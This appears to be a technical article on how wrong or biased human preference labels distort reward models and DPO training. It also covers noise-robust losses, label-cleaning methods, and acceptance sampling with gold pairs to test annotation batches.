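If response A's true reward margin over response B is 2, annotators choose A 88% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 73% of them favour A, and a reward model that fits them learns a margin of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, which is half the true margin. The model still ranks A above B, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, because flips move the probability of choosing A towards one half without crossing it.

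| True margin | A wins, no flips | A wins, 20% flips | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

Wrong labels shrink large margins the most. Even when everybody prefers one response, 20% of the labels favor the other, so no learned margin can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

This uneven shrinkage can put responses in the wrong order if the model compares them only indirectly. Suppose A is 4 points above C, B is 2 points above D, and D is 1.9 above C. B is then 3.9 above C, slightly worse than A. With 20% flips, the model learns that A is 1.32 above C but that B is 0.99 + 0.95 = 1.94 above C, so it ranks B above A. Such lopsided chains are rare in real data, but reward models make indirect comparisons all the time because most responses appear in only one pair.

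Flips also make each label less informative. In a close pair, a small change in the true margin moves the label's probability only (1 − 2e) times as far as it would without flips, while the label is just as random as before. The information per label depends on the square of that factor:

information kept, close pairs = (1 − 2e)²

When 20% of labels are flipped, a label on an evenly matched pair carries 36% as much information as a clean label, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision. At 30% flips it takes about 6 times as many, and at 40% it takes 25 times as many. The loss is greater for pairs where one response is clearly better. At a reward margin of 2, flipping 20% of labels leaves only 19% of the information.

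Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a matching result in *Provably Robust DPO* for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. For their version of DPO, the error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e). The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so offsetting that factor takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

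The same expression relates kappa to the information in each label. If annotators are right with probability p = 1 − e, kappa is (2p − 1)², which equals (1 − 2e)². A kappa of 0.46 therefore suggests, very roughly, that each label carries a little under half the information of an error-free one. This is more useful to a developer than calling 0.46 "moderate", but it assumes that the errors are random.

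### Systematic errors can reverse a preference

Suppose the shorter response in a pair is better by a margin of 0.5, so careful annotators choose it 62% of the time. Now suppose 30% of labels come from people who always pick the longer response. The shorter one then gets 0.7 × 0.62 = 44% of labels, and the model learns a margin of −0.26, which reverses the preference. If the same 30% of labels were coin flips, the shorter response would get another 15%, for a total of 59%, and the model would learn a weaker preference for it, with a margin of 0.35.

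In pairs where the longer response is better by 0.5, labels that follow length raise the learned margin to 1.02. Across both kinds of pair, the model scores responses as if length were worth 0.64 by itself and the real difference in quality were worth 0.38 instead of 0.5. Training an assistant to score well on this model will then make its answers longer.

If enough labels favour the longer response regardless of quality, the majority will prefer a worse response that is longer. This happens when about 20% of labels follow length if the better response's reward margin is 0.5, and about 43% if the margin is 2. Collecting more labels of this kind then makes the model more certain of the wrong answer. Testing the model on held-out labels from the same annotators wouldn't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same error.

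### Flipping HH-RLHF labels on purpose

Wu also trained reward models from DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion) on HH-RLHF, after randomly reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training labels. Based on a curve fitted to the results, the average margin halves when 16.3% of the labels are reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

Accuracy on the test set was much less sensitive:

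| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

When 50% of the labels are flipped, they contain no information and accuracy is at chance, so the model trained on the original labels must have matched about 67% of test labels. The model trained with 30% of the labels flipped had lost about a quarter of that advantage over guessing.

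Wu treats the shrinking margin as damage that accuracy hides. But halving every margin would leave the ranking of responses unchanged, and a developer can compensate for smaller rewards when training the assistant. A better sign of damage is how often a corrupted model preferred a different response from the uncorrupted one. This happened on 11% of test pairs at 10% flips, 20% at 30% and 44% at 50%. (Some of these reversals would occur between any two training runs.)

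Gemma's halving point is also higher than the formula allows. If a model fitted the labels exactly, its margins would halve by the time 25% of the labels were flipped. Wu trained each model for only one pass through the data, so the fit was probably far from exact.

The models trained on flipped labels relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.22 with 10% flipped and 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50% it was 0.15, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.39. Wu's main comparison, of 0.16 with 0.39, mixes the two measures. Labels flipped half the time contain no information about length, so the rank correlation at 50% must come from the pretrained model or the training procedure.

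Wu also reversed every label in either the closest 30% of pairs or the clearest 30%. Reversing the close pairs reduced the average margin to almost zero and changed the model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were reversed. This could be a problem because annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

The result needs replicating, because the usual loss predicts the opposite, that reversed labels on the clearest pairs should pull the model furthest in the wrong direction. Other evidence from HH-RLHF also makes it surprising. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, sorted pairs by the difference between the two responses' scores and asked GPT-4 to label a sample. In the fifth with the smallest differences, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels less than half the time.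 Reversing labels that are no better than chance should do little harm.

**Choosing the best of many responses.** Wu next tested best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. An AI model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the uncorrupted reward model graded the ones each reward model picked. Selection by the uncorrupted model raised the grade by 0.335. With 50% of labels flipped, selection was no better than random, as expected from a model trained on random labels. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with N, but this would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores is higher than a typical single score.

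The grader was also imperfect, because Wu trained it on HH-RLHF labels that were already noisy. Wu estimates the original error rate at 10% to 15%, which looks low because HH-RLHF's 63% agreement suggests about 24%. Independent errors at rates e₁ and e₂ combine to a total rate of e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂, so DeBERTa's halving point of 16.3% corresponds to a total error rate of about 25% on Wu's estimate, or 32% if the original rate was 24%.

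### Why accuracy survives so many flips

Before these experiments, the best-known result was that reward models tolerate random flips in 30% to 40% of their training labels. It comes from *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), in which Shen, Sharma and Qin flipped labels in four datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy.

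Percentage of peak accuracy understates how much a model has lost. If a model's peak is 70%, guessing already achieves 71% of that peak. A model that keeps 79% of its peak is right on 55% of pairs and has lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. The lowest figure was for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF, while every model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels, kept at least 93%.

The tolerance of 30% to 40% flipped labels and Wu's halved margins are consistent, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. Shen and colleagues found that flips moved predicted probabilities towards 50% without reversing most of them. In Wu's models, confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none when 50% of labels were flipped, while confident wrong predictions did not increase. Flips can even make predicted probabilities more realistic. On UltraFeedback,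 30% flips cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the original model was overconfident.

The sign is certain to survive only with unlimited data. With a limited number of labels, each learned margin also has a sampling error, and a shrunken margin is easier for that error to reverse. Suppose the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.3:

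| Labels flipped | Correct order, true margin 2 | Correct order, true margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 20% | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 30% | 98% | 74% |
| 40% | 85% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 30% of its training labels flipped, a reward model would lose almost no accuracy on a test set of clear pairs but would already make many more mistakes on close pairs. Close pairs matter more as assistants improve and their responses become harder to tell apart.

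Newer experiments fit this pattern. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained with 50% of its labels flipped scored at chance on RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. The paper's own method kept some useful ranking ability, which must have come from the starting model, since the labels carried no information about which response was better. That method also reached a higher peak score with 10% to 20% of labels flipped than with none. The proposed explanation is that mild noise discourages shortcuts, but this is not a good reason to add errors to a batch.

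*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless answer. The relationship between the amount of data and performance persisted, but the paper suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise. As expected under the Bradley-Terry model, these errors fell mostly on close pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that training would tolerate the same rate of careless mistakes spread over all pairs.

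### Flips that follow length

Few experiments compare random and systematic errors. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) did so in *Learning Where It Matters* by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on HH-RLHF with DPO and several other methods. They flipped labels either at random or in a way that favoured shorter responses.

Even a few length-dependent flips can matter, because they all shift the labels in the same direction. If the longer response had won 55% of the original labels, flipping 10% of all labels to favour the shorter one would reduce this to 45%, turning a mild preference for longer responses into a mild preference for shorter ones.

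In the experiment, Dr.DPO, a method for noisy labels from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), did worse than ordinary DPO once length-dependent label flips reached 20%. Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs where the label contradicts the model, which is sensible for random errors. But if the model has learned to prefer short responses, Dr.DPO will also give less weight to correct labels that favor long ones, which may explain the result.

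### Label smoothing and corrected losses

Developers can try to compensate for flipped labels by changing the loss. When the model favours the chosen response by a margin of m, the ordinary loss is L(m), but if the label was wrong, the loss should have been L(−m).

**Label smoothing** treats each label as only probably right:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) × L(m) + e × L(−m)

With e = 0.2, the best-fitting margin for a pair that always gets the same label is 1.39, whereas under the ordinary loss the margin would keep growing. Smoothing therefore stops the model from becoming very confident because of a single label, but it doesn't undo the flips. In the example, flips have already reduced a margin of 2 to 0.99, and smoothing applies the same shrinkage again, which reduces it to 0.56.

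**The corrected loss** subtracts what flipped labels contribute on average:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(m) − e × L(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

If 73% of the noisy labels favour A, the average weight on "A is better" becomes (0.73 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.88. This is the true probability, so the learned margin returns to 2. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call the DPO version robust DPO, or rDPO. It assumes that every label is equally likely to flip and that the developer knows the rate. In practice they choose the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

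The correction works on average over many labels, but most pairs have only one label. For a single label, the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows, because the subtracted term grows too. A large model that can memorise individual pairs may therefore become overconfident about them, including the mislabelled ones.

A third option is to build the flips into the predicted probability:

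loss = −ln(e + (1 − 2e) × P(chosen preferred to rejected))

The average of this loss differs from the ordinary loss on clean labels, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object to, but with enough data it is still lowest at the true margin. A practical advantage is that a label the model confidently contradicts has almost no influence on training.

In experiments on film reviews and HH-RLHF, rDPO was more robust to noisy preferences than DPO or label smoothing. Researchers still test such methods mainly by flipping every label with the same probability, which is exactly the kind of error that the correction assumes. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, compares standard, smoothed and corrected reward models at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%.

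Results without artificially flipped labels are less encouraging. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) trained Llama3-8B on four preference datasets and scored its responses with a separate reward model. Without any data cleaning, rDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF. This isn't conclusive, because the two methods may need different training settings, but it suggests that a loss designed for noise won't necessarily help with real labels.

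### A separate error rate for each annotator

If some annotators are more careful than others, a single flip rate gives their labels too little weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the right answers and the annotators' error rates together. For two-way choices with equal error rates in both directions, the steps are:

1. Take the majority label on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
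2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match these answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose an annotator who is 90% accurate chooses A, and two who are each 60% accurate choose B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)² = 9/2.25 = 4, so A has an 80% probability of being right even though two of the three annotators chose B. The full method also allows an annotator's error rate to vary with the right answer, which would reveal someone who errs mainly when the better response is on the left.

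The method assumes that every pair has one right answer and that annotators make mistakes independently. It also needs several labels per pair, which most pairs in a typical batch don't have. It can still estimate annotators' accuracies from the overlap set.

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett, Collins-Thompson and Horvitz introduced in 2013, combines the same idea with the Bradley-Terry model. If annotator k has reliability r, then:

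P(k chooses A) = r × P + (1 − r) × (1 − P)

This is the formula for random flips, with a separate flip rate, 1 − r, for each annotator. An annotator with r = 1 is faithful, and one with r = 0.5 labels at random. Because the scores link different pairs, Crowd-BT can compare annotators who never labelled the same pair, if enough responses appear in more than one pair or the scores come from a model that generalises.

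Both methods can treat differences in taste as errors. Suppose 60% of annotators consistently prefer short answers and 40% consistently prefer long ones. Crowd-BT can fit these labels by giving the minority a reliability below 0.5, which turns each of their choices into evidence for the opposite answer. Shared bias is as much of a problem. If most annotators judge by length, they will get the highest reliability, and the few who read carefully will look unreliable.

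### Errors that depend on the pair

Annotators' mistakes are more common on some pairs than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces FA-DPO, which uses features such as length to learn the probability that each pair's label is flipped. In tests with simulated flips whose likelihood depended on the pair, the other methods' accuracy fell sharply as flips became more common, and FA-DPO was the most accurate at every flip rate tested. Its estimated flip probabilities were close to the true ones.

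The true flip probabilities of real labels are unknown. If annotators choose the longer response more often than expected, they may be skimming or they may really prefer detail. Learning flip probabilities from the labels alone requires an assumption about which is true, whereas gold pairs can provide evidence.

Another approach is to use a loss that tolerates pair-dependent errors without estimating them. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a loss S that ranges from 0 to 2, where the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to 2. If a pair's labels flip at rate e, the average loss is:

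(1 − e) × S + e × (2 − S) = 2e + (1 − 2e) × S

For any flip rate below 50%, a model that minimises S on every pair also minimises this average, even if e varies between pairs. The ordinary loss lacks this property because it can grow without limit when the model confidently contradicts a label.

The guarantee requires that some available reward model ranks every pair correctly and that no pair has a flip rate of 50% or more. In the length example, most labels on the affected pairs are wrong, so the guarantee fails in the case that matters most. Another drawback is that the model learns which response is better but not how strongly people prefer it, because a response that wins 51% of labels and one that wins 99% both push the margin in the same direction without limit.

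Muslimani and colleagues tested their loss on simulated control tasks and a racing game, not on language models. In one racing test with the ordinary loss, a few preferences that the reward model couldn't fit kept the weight on forward progress down to 0.5. With the new loss, the weight was 7.0, and the resulting drivers' average lap was about seven seconds faster. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies the same family of losses to noisy preferences, including an artificial dataset of handwritten digits with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped.

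A third approach is to find labels that differ from those on similar items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches each labelled response to model predictions for responses with a similar meaning, and leaves the worst matches out of training. On HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. The best of 15 existing methods reached 0.066, which is most of the same gain. Safety scores for assistants trained with the resulting reward model improved modestly, for example from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test with Qwen2.5-7B.

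These experiments used ratings of single responses and a small network, so the gains may differ for pairwise labels. The method works best when the developer leaves out about as many labels as are wrong, which requires knowing the error rate. It also assumes that correct labels resemble those on similar items. If annotators always favour long responses, their errors will resemble each other too, and the method will keep them.

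Cho and colleagues down-weight pairs whose margins fall sharply when the model's parameters change slightly. This worked better than Dr.DPO under both random and length-dependent flips, though it needed about twice as much computation per step as a simpler method. But it identifies wrong labels only weakly. With 20% of labels flipped, 30.1% of the most down-weighted fifth were wrong, compared with 16.9% of the least down-weighted fifth.

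### How well automatic cleaning works

A developer can remove or flip suspicious labels before training instead of changing the loss. Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of doing this on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with DPO. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave each trained model's responses.

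| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward models trained on the same labels disagree: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward models trained on the same labels disagree: flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
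| Most of six public reward models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six public reward models disagree: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing labels beat flipping them in 11 of these 12 comparisons. Only one of the 13 methods raised the score on all four datasets. It removed the labels that conflicted with the rankings of most of the six public reward models. With four other base models, this method helped every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but had mixed results on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

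Much of the benefit may come from removing poor prompts rather than wrong labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed HelpSteer2 items and found many poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions and requests to describe products without any data about them. Flipping a pair's label would leave its poor prompt in the training data.

The scores may also be biased towards this kind of cleaning. If six reward models are used to select which labels to keep, the remaining data will reflect their preferences, and a seventh reward model may well have similar ones. Yeh and Li also used GPT-4o to compare responses from models trained with and without cleaning, but they count ties as successes, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean the two models are equally good.

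Their average scores hardly support their conclusion that the best share to remove is 20% to 30%. Across two methods and four datasets, the share with the best average score was 10% in four cases, 20% in one, 30% in two and 40% in one. The proportion of comparisons won or tied peaked at 20% or 30% in five of the eight cases, but each case used only 200 prompts.

*RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped the labels that the model contradicted, which were 25% of labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a summarisation dataset. The paper reports that flipping had a net positive effect on the assistants it then trained. Yeh and Li found the opposite on HH-RLHF with a similar method, so the result seems to depend on details of the training or evaluation.

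Cleaning labels with a model trained on them can make systematic errors worse. In the length example, 44% of labels correctly favour the shorter response, but the model learns to prefer the longer one, so it will flag exactly those 44% as errors. Whether the developer removes or flips them, every remaining label on these pairs will be wrong. Outside judges avoid this only if they don't have the same bias.

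Lin and colleagues removed pairs whose two responses had similar scores, rather than pairs with disputed labels. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the pairs it scored furthest apart, whichever response the label favoured, and trained again. Keeping 60% of pairs raised a Llama-2-7B assistant's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 80% to 90%, as judged by GPT-4. Randomly chosen pairs gave 80% at best. Two other models gained 5 and 11 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several cut-offs, chosen on the same test.

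The reward models' own accuracy hardly changed, but the average probability they gave to the preferred response rose. Lin and colleagues call this average calibrated accuracy. A model trained without close pairs will naturally be more confident, so the increase isn't evidence that it ranks responses better.

Automatic estimates of label error can also be unreliable. Pan and colleagues used the error-detection tool Cleanlab, which flagged 39% of HH-RLHF but only 1% to 6% of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. The HH-RLHF figure covers 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they apparently treated each response as a separate item labelled good or bad. A poor response that beat a worse one would then look like an error, even though the annotator was right to prefer it.

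## Testing a batch before accepting it

Before cleaning individual labels, a buyer has to decide whether to accept the batch. Manufacturers have long made this decision by acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a random sample of a delivery and reject the whole delivery if the sample has too many defects. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to annotated data.

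The buyer has to choose two error rates and two risks. A batch should pass at the acceptable error rate and fail at the unacceptable rate. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting one at the unacceptable rate. The range between the two rates is the indifference zone, where the buyer doesn't much mind whether the batch passes or fails.

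Klie and colleagues use acceptable error rates of 1% or 2% and unacceptable error rates of 3% or 5%. Almost any batch of preference labels would fail these tests. Even OpenAI's researchers had an implied error rate of about 16% when they compared summaries.

For preference data, it seems more reasonable to accept batches with 15% error and reject those with 30%, with a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%. If errors are random, a label on a close pair keeps (1 − 2e)² of its information, where e is the error rate. That is 49% at 15% error and 16% at 30%, so a label from the worse batch carries about a third as much information as one from the better batch.

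### Finding the smallest sample

Suppose the buyer measures errors on gold pairs. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k errors in n labels is:

P(k errors) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × e^k × (1 − e)^(n − k)

Adding this up from zero to c gives the chance that a batch passes when the buyer allows c errors. The search for the smallest plan then works as follows:

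1. Start with c = 0.
2. Find the largest sample in which a batch with 15% error still passes at least 95% of the time.
3. Find the smallest sample in which a batch with 30% error passes at most 10% of the time.
4. If the smallest sample from step 3 is no bigger than the largest from step 2, use it. Otherwise, raise c by one and repeat.

| Errors allowed | Fewest gold pairs that catch a bad batch | Most gold pairs that spare a good batch |
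|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 29 | 18 |
| 12 | 57 | 53 |
| 13 | 60 | 58 |
| 14 | 64 | 64 |

The smallest sample that meets both requirements is 64 gold pairs. The buyer accepts the batch if 14 or fewer of them are labelled wrong and otherwise rejects it. The exact risks are 4.9% and 9.7%. In the indifference zone, a batch with a 20% error rate passes 71% of the time, and one with a 25% error rate passes 34% of the time.

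The 9.7% is the chance that a batch with 30% error is accepted, not the chance that an accepted batch is bad. Klie and colleagues similarly misinterpret the consumer's risk as a probability about accepted batches. The share of accepted batches that are bad depends on how common bad batches are. If one batch in five has 30% error and the rest have 15%, 2.5% of accepted batches are bad, but if four in five have 30% error, the share rises to 29%.

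The formula changes slightly if experts inspect labels from the batch itself, because each inspected label leaves fewer to draw from. The correct distribution is then the hypergeometric, which Klie and colleagues recommend when the sample is more than a tenth of the batch. Their Python package does the search, and *AccSamplingDesign* (Truong, Miranda and Kissling, 2026) presents an R package that also plots the chance of acceptance at each error rate.

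### Stopping early

Double sampling starts with a smaller sample and takes a second only if the first is inconclusive. Clinical trials use the same idea. *Comprehensive molecular characterization of gastric cancer patients* describes a trial planned around response rates of 15% and 30%. The researchers would treat 30 patients and abandon the therapy if four or fewer responded. Otherwise they would treat 28 more and abandon it if 13 or fewer of all 58 responded.

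Counting errors instead of responses, a buyer would check 30 gold labels and accept the batch if at most four were wrong. Otherwise, the buyer would check 28 more and accept if at most 13 of the 58 were wrong. A batch with 15% error passes at the first stage 52% of the time, so it needs 43 gold labels on average. The consumer's risk is 14%, which is higher than in the single-sample plan.

In sequential sampling, the buyer checks one label at a time and keeps a running score. With the same rates and risks as the 64-pair plan, each error adds ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 to the score and each correct label adds ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The buyer rejects the batch if the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and accepts it if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. The buyer can accept after as few as 12 labels if all are correct, or reject after as few as five if all are wrong. The test needs roughly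 35 labels on average, whether the error rate is 15% or 30%.

In the indifference zone, the score can go a long time without reaching either decision limit. Klie and colleagues therefore stop checking once they reach the size of the single sample, and use its cut-off to accept or reject the batch.

Early stopping saves the most work when an expert has to read each pair. It saves little when the batch arrives with all its gold pairs already labelled, since a computer can check 64 labels against the gold answers as easily as 35.

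### How much inspection this saves

The alternative is to estimate the error rate with a confidence interval, which takes a large sample. According to Klie and colleagues, an error rate of about 5% estimated from 100 inspected labels has a margin of plus or minus four percentage points. They found that capped sequential sampling reduced the number of inspections by up to half compared with confidence intervals.

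They also simulated 1,000 inspections for each plan on two datasets whose errors other researchers had counted. CoNLL 2003, in which annotators marked names in news text, has errors in 6.42% of its 3,380 sentences. IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, has errors in 2.01% of its 24,799 items. The strict plans accept at an error rate of 1% and reject at 3%, and the relaxed plans accept at 2% and reject at 5%.

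| Dataset and plan | Single sample | Capped sequential (average) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 92 | 803 to 1,389 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 98 | 288 to 443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 462 | 992 to 1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 155 | 260 to 501 |

The simulations rejected CoNLL 2003 almost every time. They gave mixed results for IMDB under the strict plans, as expected in the indifference zone, and mostly accepted it under the relaxed ones. The saving isn't guaranteed, since a single sample for the relaxed IMDB test is larger than the smaller of the two confidence-interval samples. A confidence interval also gives the buyer an estimate of the error rate, not just a pass or fail.

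These tests assume that the inspector always recognises an error, which is much less plausible for preferences.

### An error in the printed plans

Any plan taken from Klie and colleagues is worth recalculating before use. For a batch of 1,000 labels, one figure caption lists a strict plan of 428 inspections and a relaxed plan of 425, both allowing eight errors. The 425 is almost certainly a misprint for 245. A batch at the acceptable 2% error rate contains 20 errors. A buyer who inspected 425 labels would find 8.5 of them on average, and so would reject about half of such batches.

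The consumer's risks in the settings table also don't match the plans. The table gives 10% for the strict plan and 20% for the relaxed one, but running the algorithm shows that 428 and 245 inspections correspond to risks of 5% and 10%. With the risks in the table, the strict plan would be 360 inspections allowing seven errors, and the relaxed plan 175 allowing six. The strict double plan rejects a batch only if it finds more than 11 errors, so it can never reject a batch of 1,000 with 1% error, which contains only ten.

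None of this undermines the method. It does affect how much inspection a buyer pays for.

### Choosing gold pairs

The 64-pair plan requires gold pairs with defensible answers. If one gold answer in 20 is wrong, a batch with a true error rate of 15% appears to have an error rate of 0.15 + 0.05 − 2 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 18.5%, and the chance of rejecting it rises from 5% to 19%.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend testing with pairs that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. To find these, they run a reward model on the unlabelled pairs and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched over 90% of the existing labels in the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions. They suggest that experts then check the selection.

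That check matters because some of the remaining answers may be wrong, and the model may be confident for a bad reason, such as an answer's length.

The two recommendations partly conflict. Gold pairs can have the same format as ordinary pairs, but choosing the clearest ones makes them easier, so their error rate doesn't estimate the error rate of the batch. The 15% and 30% limits should come from a trial in which annotators known to be careful label the same kind of gold pairs.

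Liu and colleagues tested whether it matters that gold pairs resemble ordinary ones. They recruited 90 people online to choose the safer of two responses in each of nine pairs, two of them gold. Half the participants saw gold pairs that looked ordinary. The other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

| Gold pairs | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold answers right | At least one gold answer wrong |
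|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking pairs separated good annotators from bad ones by 11 points, and the instructions separated them by seven. With 45 people per version and seven pairs per person, that four-point advantage could easily be chance. Each of the seven pairs also had a clear winner according to a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether gold pairs predict accuracy on close pairs.

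**Recognisable pairs.** If a buyer keeps reusing a small set of gold pairs, annotators will eventually recognise them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes workers flagging repeated gold questions to each other. Suppose annotators recognise 30% of the gold pairs and answer those correctly. A batch with 30% error then appears to have 21%, and passes about 64% of the time instead of 10%. One remedy is to generate new gold pairs with a program, for example by copying a good response and changing a date or a sum in the copy.

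The buyer should also place the gold pairs at random and keep the vendor from choosing which labels count. Even so, annotators may adjust their effort to the test. In Liu and colleagues' theoretical model, an annotator who is paid for passing reduces effort to just enough to pass. Adding gold pairs then reduces uncertainty about the result much more slowly than it would if effort were fixed.

### When errors cluster by annotator or session

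The plan also assumes that errors are independent. In practice, one careless annotator or one bad afternoon can produce many of them.

*Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* (Hund, Bedrick and Pagano, 2015) corrects for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels from each annotator and ρ is the intraclass correlation of their errors. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective number of independent labels, as in the earlier example of 1,000 annotators under shared working conditions.

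Suppose the buyer picks eight annotators at random from a large workforce and checks eight gold labels from each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.7, so the 64 labels give about as much information as 38 independent ones. The risk of rejecting a good batch rises to roughly 10%, and the risk of accepting a bad one rises to roughly 16%. With four annotators and 16 labels each, these risks are about 14% and 21%.

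More labels from the same few annotators can't fully solve this. In *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013) planned checks on household records kept by community health workers in Rwanda. They wanted to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 25%, with misclassification risks of at most 10%. If errors were independent, 20 randomly chosen households would have been enough. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors by the same worker, they needed 27 households from nine workers, 45 from three or 136 from two.

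They also give a minimum number of workers, which is ρ times the sample size needed without clustering. For the 64-pair plan and a ρ of 0.1, this is 6.4, so a buyer who samples fewer than seven annotators cannot meet both risk limits, however many gold pairs each one labels. The 0.1 is an assumption for preference labels. Estimating ρ from a small pilot is risky because the usual estimate was well below the true value in Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues' simulations with only four workers.

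A better sample includes every annotator, with gold pairs in proportion to the number of labels each contributed. The buyer is judging this batch, not the vendor's whole workforce, so differences between annotators no longer add to the sampling error if everyone who worked on the batch is in the sample. For 32 annotators with equal workloads, the buyer could give each of them two gold pairs, one at a random point in each half of their work. This also spreads the sample over different sessions and times of day.

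A batch can still pass with a very bad annotator in it. If one of 16 annotators clicks at random and the others have 15% error, the overall error rate is 17% and the batch passes about 87% of the time. Finding that person takes more gold pairs per annotator. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites a rule of thumb, from tasks such as estimating prices, that the number of control questions should be the square root of the number of labels. By that rule, an annotator with 400 labels would get 20 gold pairs. Someone clicking at random would get about ten of them wrong, compared with about three for a careful annotator.

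### Gold pairs, experts, overlap and repeats

Gold pairs are one way to test a batch. The table compares how much work each method needs to distinguish a 15% error rate from a 30% one, at the same risks of wrongly accepting or rejecting a batch. It assumes that errors are independent and that experts are right 84% of the time.

| Test | Work needed | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold pairs | 64 gold labels, plus expert time to prepare the pairs | Carelessness; biases that the experts don't share | Poor judgement on close pairs; annotators who recognise gold pairs |
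| Expert review of ordinary labels | About 170 expert judgements | Errors on the pairs the buyer will train on | Biases that the expert shares |
| Overlap agreement | About 70 pairs with two labels each | Random errors; different readings of the instructions | Biases that annotators share; copied answers |
| Repeated pairs | About 70 second labels from the same annotators | Random clicking; lack of a settled opinion | Any rule applied consistently, such as always choosing the longer response |

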